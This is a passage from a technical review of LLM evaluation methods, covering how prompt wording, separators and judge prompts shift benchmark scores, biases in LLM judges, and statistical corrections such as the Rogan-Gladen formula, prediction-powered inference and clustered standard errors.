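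On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the prompts ranked the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (K × (K² − 1))

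where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two prompts. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of prompts. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, under all 12 prompts.

| Benchmark | ρ with rules | ρ with a judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 prompts |
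|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations in the first three rows use the same four open models for both scorers, and those for MATH use all seven. Adding the three commercial models raises the judge's correlation on GPQA Diamond from 0.50 to 0.90, probably because those models are clearly stronger and rank highest under every prompt.

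The rules for MATH simplify mathematical expressions and check whether two are equal. They gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so better rules can remedy rigid matching without a judge.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model's answer changed between right and wrong on nearly half of the sampled questions depending on the prompt. The total scores stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The ranking of the four open models also remained unstable with the judge. The conclusion that prompts have minimal impact on correctness is therefore too strong for this benchmark.

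Su and colleagues' results come from the kinds of scoring that Hua and colleagues distrust. Su and colleagues' harness appears to have scored the open models by comparing probabilities. OpenAI's interface didn't provide these for GPT-4o, so they had it write an answer and searched the text for a letter. The harness's search pattern failed to parse the answers, so they wrote another, but they don't report how many answers the new one missed. A score of 33% could mean that the question mark made GPT-4o answer incorrectly, or that it led GPT-4o to phrase correct answers in a form the pattern didn't recognise.

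Separators seem to affect the models as well as the scoring. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at looking up an entry in a list ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues' measure of how strongly the model focused on the right entry was 25% higher with a newline than with a space.

The two studies changed different things, and neither had a judge or a careful parser mark written answers under all 30 separators, which is the test that would best reconcile them. Su and colleagues' results are good evidence that MMLU scores from harnesses with different separators aren't comparable. Hua and colleagues provide good evidence that a large swing between prompts doesn't by itself show a change in what the model can do, so an evaluator who sees one should read some of the answers marked wrong before drawing conclusions about the model.

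### Wording effects with an exact scorer

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether wording affects more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, by checking the number of words in their replies, which a computer can count without a judge or an answer parser. The researchers asked 13 models 100 short questions, each to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three replies to each version of the instruction. The table shows the share of replies with the right number of words, averaged over the 11 models that weren't from Google.

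| Instruction | Right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

A second run of "Answer using exactly N words" gave 49.2%, so random variation can't explain a 20-point drop. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain it either, since "Do not fail to" didn't lower the success rate. In a further test on nine models, the plain instruction succeeded 54.9% of the time, while an equally positive sentence with the number at the end succeeded 36.7% of the time, close to the 33.8% for the "Avoid" version.

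Replacing the plain instruction with "Use no word count except N" also reversed the ranking of 24.1% of the pairs of models. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Each model's score is based on 300 replies, so some closely matched models would have swapped places by chance.

Few people would write "Use no word count except eight", and a benchmark that included many such sentences would underestimate how well models perform in ordinary use. But any benchmark author might put the number at the end of a normal sentence without thinking about it. These results show that wording can affect the model's behaviour even when the scorer makes no mistakes, but not how large the effect is on tasks other than following precise instructions about length or format.

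### Questions of fact and questions of belief

Researchers also give models political and social surveys to find out which values their answers express. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares three such surveys, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, with three factual benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered the questions at temperature zero.

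They measure consistency as the share of prompt versions that give a question's most common answer. This is one minus the flip rate, calculated across different prompts instead of repeated runs.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
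| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |

Belief questions were less stable under every type of change, but the difference was tiny for synonyms and largest for layout. For both kinds of question, the labels and layout of the options mattered more than the wording.

Kamal and colleagues report an overall average consistency of 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. These averages include a test that reordered the answer options, in which consistency was only 0.485 and 0.328. That result needs caution because they explain how they converted new labels back to the original letters, but not whether they did the same after reordering the options. If they compared letters without converting them, a model that chose the same option every time would look inconsistent because the option's letter had changed. Without this test, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, and the gap between them shrinks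 from about 6 points to 5.

The instability matters more for belief questions because they have no right answer. When a model's answer to a factual question changes with the layout, researchers can use the benchmark's key to see which answers are wrong. But if the model agrees with a political statement under one layout and disagrees under another, they can't tell from the data which answer, if either, is its real position. A survey score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's values.

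### Rewording the judge prompt

Hua and colleagues checked their results with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, and got almost the same accuracies, but they didn't test other wordings of the judge prompt. The task was also easy, since the judges only had to compare a response with a known answer.

Yagubyan tested a harder task, choosing between two good answers, with two judge prompts. The second prompt asked for the same decision in different words and added step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged ten questions, voting 20 times per question under each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, or 25%.

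Some verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt. In Yagubyan's main experiment, the majority of 20 votes differed from the judge's usual verdict about 3% of the time, so repeating the first prompt should have changed about one verdict in 20. Five changes are probably more than noise, but 20 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 50%. The step-by-step instructions may also have changed how the judges reasoned, in which case the test measured more than the effect of wording.

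Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the two effects on a larger scale, with 25 judges and 880 items that already had human labels. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each of two judge prompts. One pair of prompts, for example, asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The cost of rewording is

change = (agreement between the two prompts) − (agreement between repeats of the same prompt)

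If a judge gives the same verdict on 97% of items when the same prompt is run twice, and on 90% when the prompt is reworded, rewording lowers agreement by 7 percentage points.

The subtraction works only for judges that are fairly repeatable. If a judge matches its own earlier verdict only 60% of the time, rewording has little room to lower agreement further and will seem to have almost no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where agreement between repeats is below 0.90. When they ran one judge inside an agent harness, its measured sensitivity to wording fell, but only because its agreement between repeats had fallen more than its agreement between wordings.

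Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, 0.181, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The next largest was 0.057. Coherence remained the least stable task even when the team reduced the ratings to two categories, which gave judges fewer ways to differ from their earlier verdicts. Within a single model family, larger judges weren't consistently more stable.

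Such tests are easy to get wrong, and an earlier version of this benchmark had two flaws. One of its prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge whose verdict stayed the same appeared to contradict itself. It also always put the better answer first, so a judge that chose A every time looked perfect. The team withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark from existing datasets.

Some changes to a judge prompt are meant to alter the verdict. Peng and colleagues compared a flexible prompt, which allows equivalent wording, with a strict one, under which an answer must meet each requirement explicitly and completely. Weaker judges were more sensitive to the choice of prompt, and the strict prompt made gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B much more accurate. Judges were also generally more reliable when they checked one or a few requirements per call than when they checked many at once.

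A judge should also respond when the meaning of its instructions changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 paper on scoring rubrics (not the MT-Bench paper, whose title starts the same way), reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the answers. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

A judge that applies the criteria correctly wouldn't necessarily have a reversal rate of 100%. If a criterion rewards advising the patient to see a doctor, its reverse might reward advising against it, and an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both. Some of the reversed criteria may also be faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. Even so, reversal rates this low suggest that the judge often relied on a general impression of the answer. Such a judge would appear robust in a rewording test because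 the instructions have little effect on its scores.

### Notes about the answers

In software development, a judge often receives code along with information about it, such as who wrote it or whether it is a revised version. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested how this information affects verdicts. They used 5,352 pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, covering code generation, code repair and unit test writing. The judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model whose version they don't specify.

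Each note described answers A and B differently, without changing the code. In the "sentiment" condition, for example, the judge prompt described A as confident and constructive and B as hesitant and somewhat negative. In the "verbosity" condition, it described A as extended and highly detailed and B as concise. The table shows the two Qwen judges' accuracy on code generation.

| Judge and note | Correct answer is A | Correct answer is B | Average |
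|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, sentiment | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, verbosity | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, sentiment | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, verbosity | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

The sentiment note made both judges choose A more often, which raised their accuracy when A was correct and lowered it when A wasn't. Their average accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was close to guessing in all three conditions, and the notes mostly determined which answer it guessed.

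Zhao and colleagues warn that such notes can change model rankings, but the rankings that change in their data are those of the judges. When A is correct, Qwen3-4B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B without a note (67.5% to 61.0%) and less accurate with the sentiment note (76.4% to 92.6%). This reversal appears only when the analysis is limited to cases where the note favours the correct answer. Averaged over both positions, Qwen3-4B is about 20 points more accurate with or without the note. The notes could still change a ranking of coding systems if they always favoured one system's answers, as they might if only that system labelled its work as refined.

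The team tested the GPT judge only on cases where A was correct. The sentiment note raised its accuracy on code generation from 80.0% to 88.9%, and a note describing A as having rich formatting and engaging trivia lowered its accuracy on unit tests from 77.5% to 61.0%. These results show that notes influence a stronger judge too, but not whether they would raise or lower its accuracy overall.

Two other results affect how far the comparison can be trusted. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of items, because it often ran out of space before giving one, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B nearly always answered, but on code generation without a note, it gave the same verdict in two identical runs only 58.6% of the time. The sentiment note raised that to 86.1%, so an evaluator who checked only repeatability would have preferred the prompt with the misleading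 note.

If a pipeline needs such notes, swapping only the order of the answers isn't enough, because a note that stays with its answer will bias the verdict towards that answer in both positions. The evaluator also has to swap the notes between the answers and check whether the verdict depends on the code or the note.

### Putting a number on sensitivity

One common index, PSS, works question by question. As *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) defines it, the index for one question is

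S = Σ |Y(i) − Y(j)| / (number of pairs of prompts)

where Y is 1 if the model answers correctly under a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all pairs of prompts. PSS is the average of S over all questions. If a model answers a question correctly under 9 of 12 prompts, the mark differs in 9 × 3 = 27 of the 66 pairs, so S is 0.41. The highest possible value with 12 prompts is 0.55, when the model is right under six and wrong under six.

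An index of this kind can be high even when the total score hardly moves. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes global variance, which is how much the average score differs between prompts, from local variance, which is how much the result on a single question does. Suppose a model taking a 100-question test gets only questions 1 to 50 right under one prompt and only questions 51 to 100 right under another. It scores 50% both times, so the global variance is zero, even though the result on every question has changed. Global variance matters for a leaderboard, while local variance matters when an evaluator wants to know which tasks a model can do.

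Questions that a model always gets wrong also make it look stable. Suppose that under 12 prompts a model always fails 60 of 100 questions, always passes 30, and passes each of the last 10 under half of the prompts. Its PSS is 10 × 0.55 / 100 = 0.055. If we count only the 40 questions it gets right at least once, its PSS is 0.14. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* recommends leaving out the unsolved questions for this reason. Questions the model always gets right have the same effect, so a model also looks robust on a benchmark that is too easy for it.

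### Reporting a score over several prompts

Evaluators can treat the prompt as something to sample, as they do with questions. They write K versions of the prompt, run the benchmark with each, and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores a(1) to a(K):

mean = Σ a(k) / K

s = √( Σ (a(k) − mean)² / (K − 1) )

Zhan and colleagues also report the lowest score and the gap between the highest and lowest. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewords mathematics problems without changing their answers and similarly reports best-case and worst-case accuracy alongside the usual score.

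Here is an invented example with two models and five prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 74 | 71 | 62 | 73 | 70 | 70.0 | 4.7 |
| Model Y | 69 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 66 | 68.0 | 1.6 |
| X minus Y | 5 | 3 | −5 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

An evaluator who used only prompt 1 would report that X leads by 5 points, and one who used only prompt 3 would report that Y does. On average X leads by 2. The standard error of that lead is 4.0 / √5 = 1.8, and with five prompts the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 7, so it is uncertain which model is better. If 20 prompts gave the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would be roughly 0.1 to 3.9, and X's lead would be just distinguishable from zero. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and the choice of questions adds more.

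Which model is better also depends on how people will use it. X has the higher mean, but its lowest score is 62, while Y's is 66. A company that will always use one carefully tested prompt should compare the models on that prompt, or on each model's best prompt. A company whose customers write their own prompts has more reason to care about the mean and the low scores.

Real evaluations produce similar reversals. *MemToC* (2026) measures how often models answer from their training data when a tool gives them conflicting information. Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B did so most often under the original wording and least often under a paraphrase. Rewording the prompt changed a given model's score by 7 to 15 points, which was as large as most differences between models.

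*AfriSyCo* (2026) tested how much an assertive statement in a prompt influences a model's choice of answer, using content in African languages. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points with three different wordings, so the first alone would have made it look about twice as large as the third. The mean was 30.4 points, with an interval of 20.7 to 42.0 that allows for the choice of both questions and wordings. The effect appeared with all three wordings, so its existence is more certain than its size. In a separate test in Twi, a paraphrase lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2%, so even three wordings may miss the extremes.

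The gap between the best and worst prompts is a poor way to compare studies because it grows with the number of prompts tested. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected gap is about 7 points with 3 prompts, 13 with 12 and 16 with 30. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, which explains some of the difference between their large gaps and the smaller ones in other studies.

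A dozen prompts may be enough for many purposes. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got closely matching results with 12 prompts and with more than 100. The prompts need to resemble those that evaluators or users would write, since the mean and standard deviation describe only the kind of prompt in the sample. Twelve near-copies of one sentence would give a small spread but little information about how scores vary across other wordings.

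Repeating a single prompt doesn't test sensitivity to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from experimental data, and their choices could be highly stable across repeated runs of one prompt yet differ under a nearly identical one. An evaluator with a fixed budget can randomly assign one of the 12 prompts to each question. This requires no more model calls than a normal run and gives an unbiased estimate of the mean score across prompts, but a less precise estimate of how each prompt performs.

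The same method works for judge prompts, but the evaluator should first discard the versions that agree poorly with human labels, then report how much the score varies among the rest. Reasonable test prompts are usually equally valid, but human labels can show that one judge prompt is more accurate than another. Averaging a good judge prompt with a bad one would only add the bad one's errors to the score.

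## Can statistics correct for a judge's errors?

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can recover the true pass rate from the one the judge reports. Take a judge that passes or fails each answer, and let people's labels define which answers are good. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If a share θ of the answers is good, the pass rate the judge reports is

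observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The last term is the bad answers that the judge passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and it passes 62% of a system's answers, the true rate is 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 54 of the 60 good ones and 8 of the 40 bad ones, or 62 in total.

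The judge is only 2 points out here because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. They cancel exactly at a true rate of 66.7%. The judge overrates systems below that rate and underrates those above it, so a system with a true rate of 90% would score 83%, and the 30-point gap between the two systems would look like 21 points. The denominator of the formula, called Youden's J, measures this shrinkage. It is 0.7 for this judge, 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

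### When the error rates don't apply

The formula fails if the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose two vendors' systems both have a true rate of 60%, but the judge's specificity is 0.7 on one vendor's answers and 0.8 on the other's, perhaps because of self-preference. The judge passes 12 of the first vendor's 40 bad answers instead of 8, so the two equal systems score 66% and 62%. Correcting both scores with a specificity of 0.8 gives 65.7% and 60%. The false gap grows from 4 points to 5.7 because dividing by J, which restores real gaps to their full size, also enlarges false ones.

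The same thing happens over time. If an update raises the judge's specificity from 0.8 to 0.9, the observed rate falls from 62% to 58% even though the system hasn't changed. The old correction turns that 58% into 54.3%, so the system appears to have got worse. As Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted*, such corrections assume that the judge's errors stay fixed. A judge that may change therefore needs separate monitoring.

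*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested shared error rates with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the systems being judged. The questions came from two subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
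|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the shared correction makes the better model appear far worse, with high confidence. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring error rates separately for each model removes the false confidence but leaves an interval too wide to use. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

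The mathematics result is more worrying because the usual check would have missed it. J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a clear lead where there was almost none. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates, and recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals.

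### How uncertain is a corrected score?

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. If the judge grades n test answers, and the calibration sample has m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

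[ observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − θ)² × spec × (1 − spec) / m₀ + θ² × sens × (1 − sens) / m₁ ] / J²

The three terms are the uncertainties in the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. For small samples, the method also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate.

Suppose the judge in the first example grades 2,000 answers, and people label another 200, of which 120 are good and 80 bad. The formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, or a 95% margin of about ±7.4 points. But the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of ±6.8 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and report the share of the 200 answers that people labeled good. Even with unlimited judged answers, the corrected margin would only shrink to about ±6.8 points.

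Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, however many answers the judge grades. If both are 0.9, the correction is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. They then checked seven judges against these conditions, using human votes from Chatbot Arena on comparisons with Alpaca-13B. None met them, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met them.

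In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judge scores almost never did, except near the true rates where the judge's mistakes cancel. Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates of six models from 2023 on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction removed most of the bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, though they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

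That width matters for rankings. The table shows how often the six models came out in exactly the right order.

| Judge | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw scores put the systems in the wrong order. But it nearly halved GPT-4.1's success rate, because that judge's raw order was already mostly right and the correction added noise. With more labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too. An evaluator who only needs a ranking should therefore check whether the judge's errors differ between systems before correcting the scores.

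A corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If this section's first judge passed only 15% of a system's answers, the formula would give −7%. A judge that passes 20% of bad answers shouldn't pass only 15% of all answers, so unless the sample is tiny, the assumed error rates are probably wrong for that system. The code from Lee and colleagues reports negative results as zero, which hides this problem.

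The same approach works for scales with more than two grades, but it needs an error rate for each way the judge can mistake one grade for another. A five-point scale has 20 of these to estimate instead of two, and rare grades will have few labelled examples.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over all the items, then adds the average difference between the human score and the judge's score on a randomly chosen labelled sample:

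estimate = mean(judge, all items) + mean(human − judge, labelled items)

In the running example, the judge passes 62% of the 2,000 answers. Among the 200 labelled ones, it passes 16 that people failed and fails 12 that people passed, so the human pass rate is 4 / 200 = 2 points lower than the judge's. The estimate is 62 − 2 = 60%. If the labelled items are separate from the 2,000, its variance is

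Var(judge) / n + Var(human − judge) / m

where m is the number of labelled items. The judge's scores have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The differences are 1, 0 or −1, and their variance is the share of disagreements minus the squared average difference, or 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.140. The total is 0.236 / 2,000 + 0.140 / 200 = 0.00082, which gives a margin of ±5.6 points. Human labels alone would need about 294 items to do as well, so the judge has saved 94 labels.

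PPI saves labels only when the differences vary less than the human scores do. For pass/fail labels, the human variance is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.24 here, above the differences' variance of 0.14. But if people pass 95% of a system's answers, the human variance is only 0.0475, and a judge that disagrees with them on 5% of items saves no labels. Judges are therefore least useful for measuring rare failures, unless they are extremely accurate.

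A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

estimate = mean(human, labelled) + λ × [ mean(judge, unlabelled) − mean(judge, labelled) ]

This is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and does not use the judge when λ = 0. The table compares the methods' 95% margins of error for 2,000 judged answers, 200 labels and a true rate of 60%. The weaker judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7.

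| Method | Judge with 0.9 and 0.8 | Judge with 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±7.4 | ±16.8 |
| PPI | ±5.6 | ±7.9 |
| PPI++ | ±5.0 | ±6.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the last three rows holds in general. With large random samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity formula unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ gets as much precision from pass/fail data as any standard method can. The finding that no judge on Chatbot Arena beat human labels therefore applies to the older formula, not to PPI++.

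They also tried the methods on three pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair. A random 10% of the votes served as labels, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. For some pairs, 90% intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the older formula.

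PPI++ clearly did better than the other corrections, but the comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. The 41 to 49 labels in each sample would on their own give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so using the judges doesn't seem to have reduced the number of labels needed. The judges were poor at judging these close matches, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In theory PPI++ should do no worse than the labels alone, but with so few labels the estimate of λ is noisy.

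PPI++ also performed best in Fiedler's test. In mathematics, it estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value of +0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled items, so an unlucky sample of questions may explain the error.

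The older formula has one advantage, which Lee and colleagues demonstrate in simulations. It uses the labelled sample only to learn the judge's error rates, so the sample doesn't need the same share of good answers as the test. Suppose the labelled answers come from a weaker system with a true rate of 40%. The judge would pass 48% of them, so PPI would subtract 8 points from the 62% and give 54%. The older formula would still give 60%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems. Fiedler's results show how risky that assumption is, so PPI++ with a random sample of labels from each system under test is usually safer.

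*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to measures of search results, where people label single documents but the score applies to a whole query.

None of these methods makes an individual verdict trustworthy. For each judged summary, Gupta and Kumar calculated a set of scores that would contain the human score with a chosen probability. On a scale of 1 to 5, the sets contained about 3.0 scores on average for relevance and 4.9 for fluency and consistency. A judge's fluency score for one summary was therefore almost no help in predicting the human score, though an average over thousands of summaries could still be useful after correction.

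### Items that come in groups

The formulas above assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1 / n²) × Σ (s(i) − mean) × (s(j) − mean)

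Here s(i) is the score on item i, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so an evaluator who asks 100 questions ten times each can't treat the 1,000 results as independent.

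When two systems answer the same questions, Miller advises calculating the difference in their scores on each question, then the standard error of the average difference. If each system's score has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points if the scores are uncorrelated but only 2.0 if their correlation is 0.5. For corrected judge scores, Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Fiedler resamples the labelled and judged items separately and keeps each pair of answers to the same question together. Grouped questions would also need to stay together.

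Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual standard errors are adequate for test sets with thousands of items but not for those with fewer than a few hundred.

### Splitting the variance by source

An error bar covers only the sources of variation that the evaluator has measured, so a test with one judge and one prompt can't show how much the score would change with others. To find out, an evaluator runs a pilot in which several judges grade the same items under several prompts, more than once each. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. In simplified form, the variance of the average score is

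items / N + prompts / V + judges / M + (item × judge) / (N × M) + runs / (N × V × M × R)

Each name stands for the variance from that source, and N, V, M and R are the numbers of items, prompts, judges and runs. The item × judge term covers disagreement between judges about particular items, not one judge being more lenient overall.

Suppose a pilot gives variances of 0.16 for items, 0.0004 for prompts, 0.0016 for judges, 0.04 for item × judge and 0.02 for runs. The prompt and judge variances are the smallest, but they correspond to standard deviations of 2 and 4 points in the total score, and adding items doesn't reduce them.

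| Design | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt, one judge, one run | 4.9 |
| Ten runs instead of one | 4.9 |
| 5,000 items instead of 500 | 4.5 |
| Three judges instead of one | 3.6 |

An evaluator who considered only the spread between items would report an error of 2.1 points for the first design and 0.7 for the one with 5,000 items. The extra data would make the reported error far too small.

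*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this method to 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the interaction between item and judge for another 16.7%, while the wording of the prompt alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut the standard error by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

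The best use of a budget depends on the test. On MMLU, which needs no judge, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for 2.7%, so adding questions helped most. The estimates also depend on what the pilot includes. One extra MMLU prompt did not ask for a letter, which left many answers cut off, and counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%.

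Published error bars often leave out the largest sources of uncertainty. The intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard come from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. One study found that these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but that the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs once they also account for the choice of tasks and harness.

Whether to include the variance between judges depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains that models can count as a fixed set or as a sample from a larger one. A company that will always use one judge can treat it as fixed, but a claim about what any reasonable judge would find has to account for the variance between judges. Similarly, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from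 accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents, and the second is more uncertain.

Averaging over judges doesn't remove an error they share, but prediction-powered inference (PPI) can remove its effect on the average score, as long as the human labellers don't share it too.

### What no correction repairs

Every correction in this section moves the judge's score towards the score the human labellers would have given. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, but the labellers also pass a tenth of the wrong ones because they sound convincing. The labelled pass rate is then 55%, and with enough data every method will converge on that figure with a very narrow interval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that evaluators can correct for this too, but only if they know the labellers' error rates and the labellers' mistakes are independent of the judge's.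 Independence is unlikely when the same fluent answers mislead both.

A calibration sample that doesn't resemble the test can cause errors of any size. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after, while only about 20% of all the answers were correct. An evaluator who corrected the pass rate of about 92% using the error rates from before training would get 87%, more than four times the true figure. The interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because it reflects the limited number of labels, not the mismatch between the labeled answers and the current ones. Detecting the problem would require new labels on a random sample of the current system's answers.

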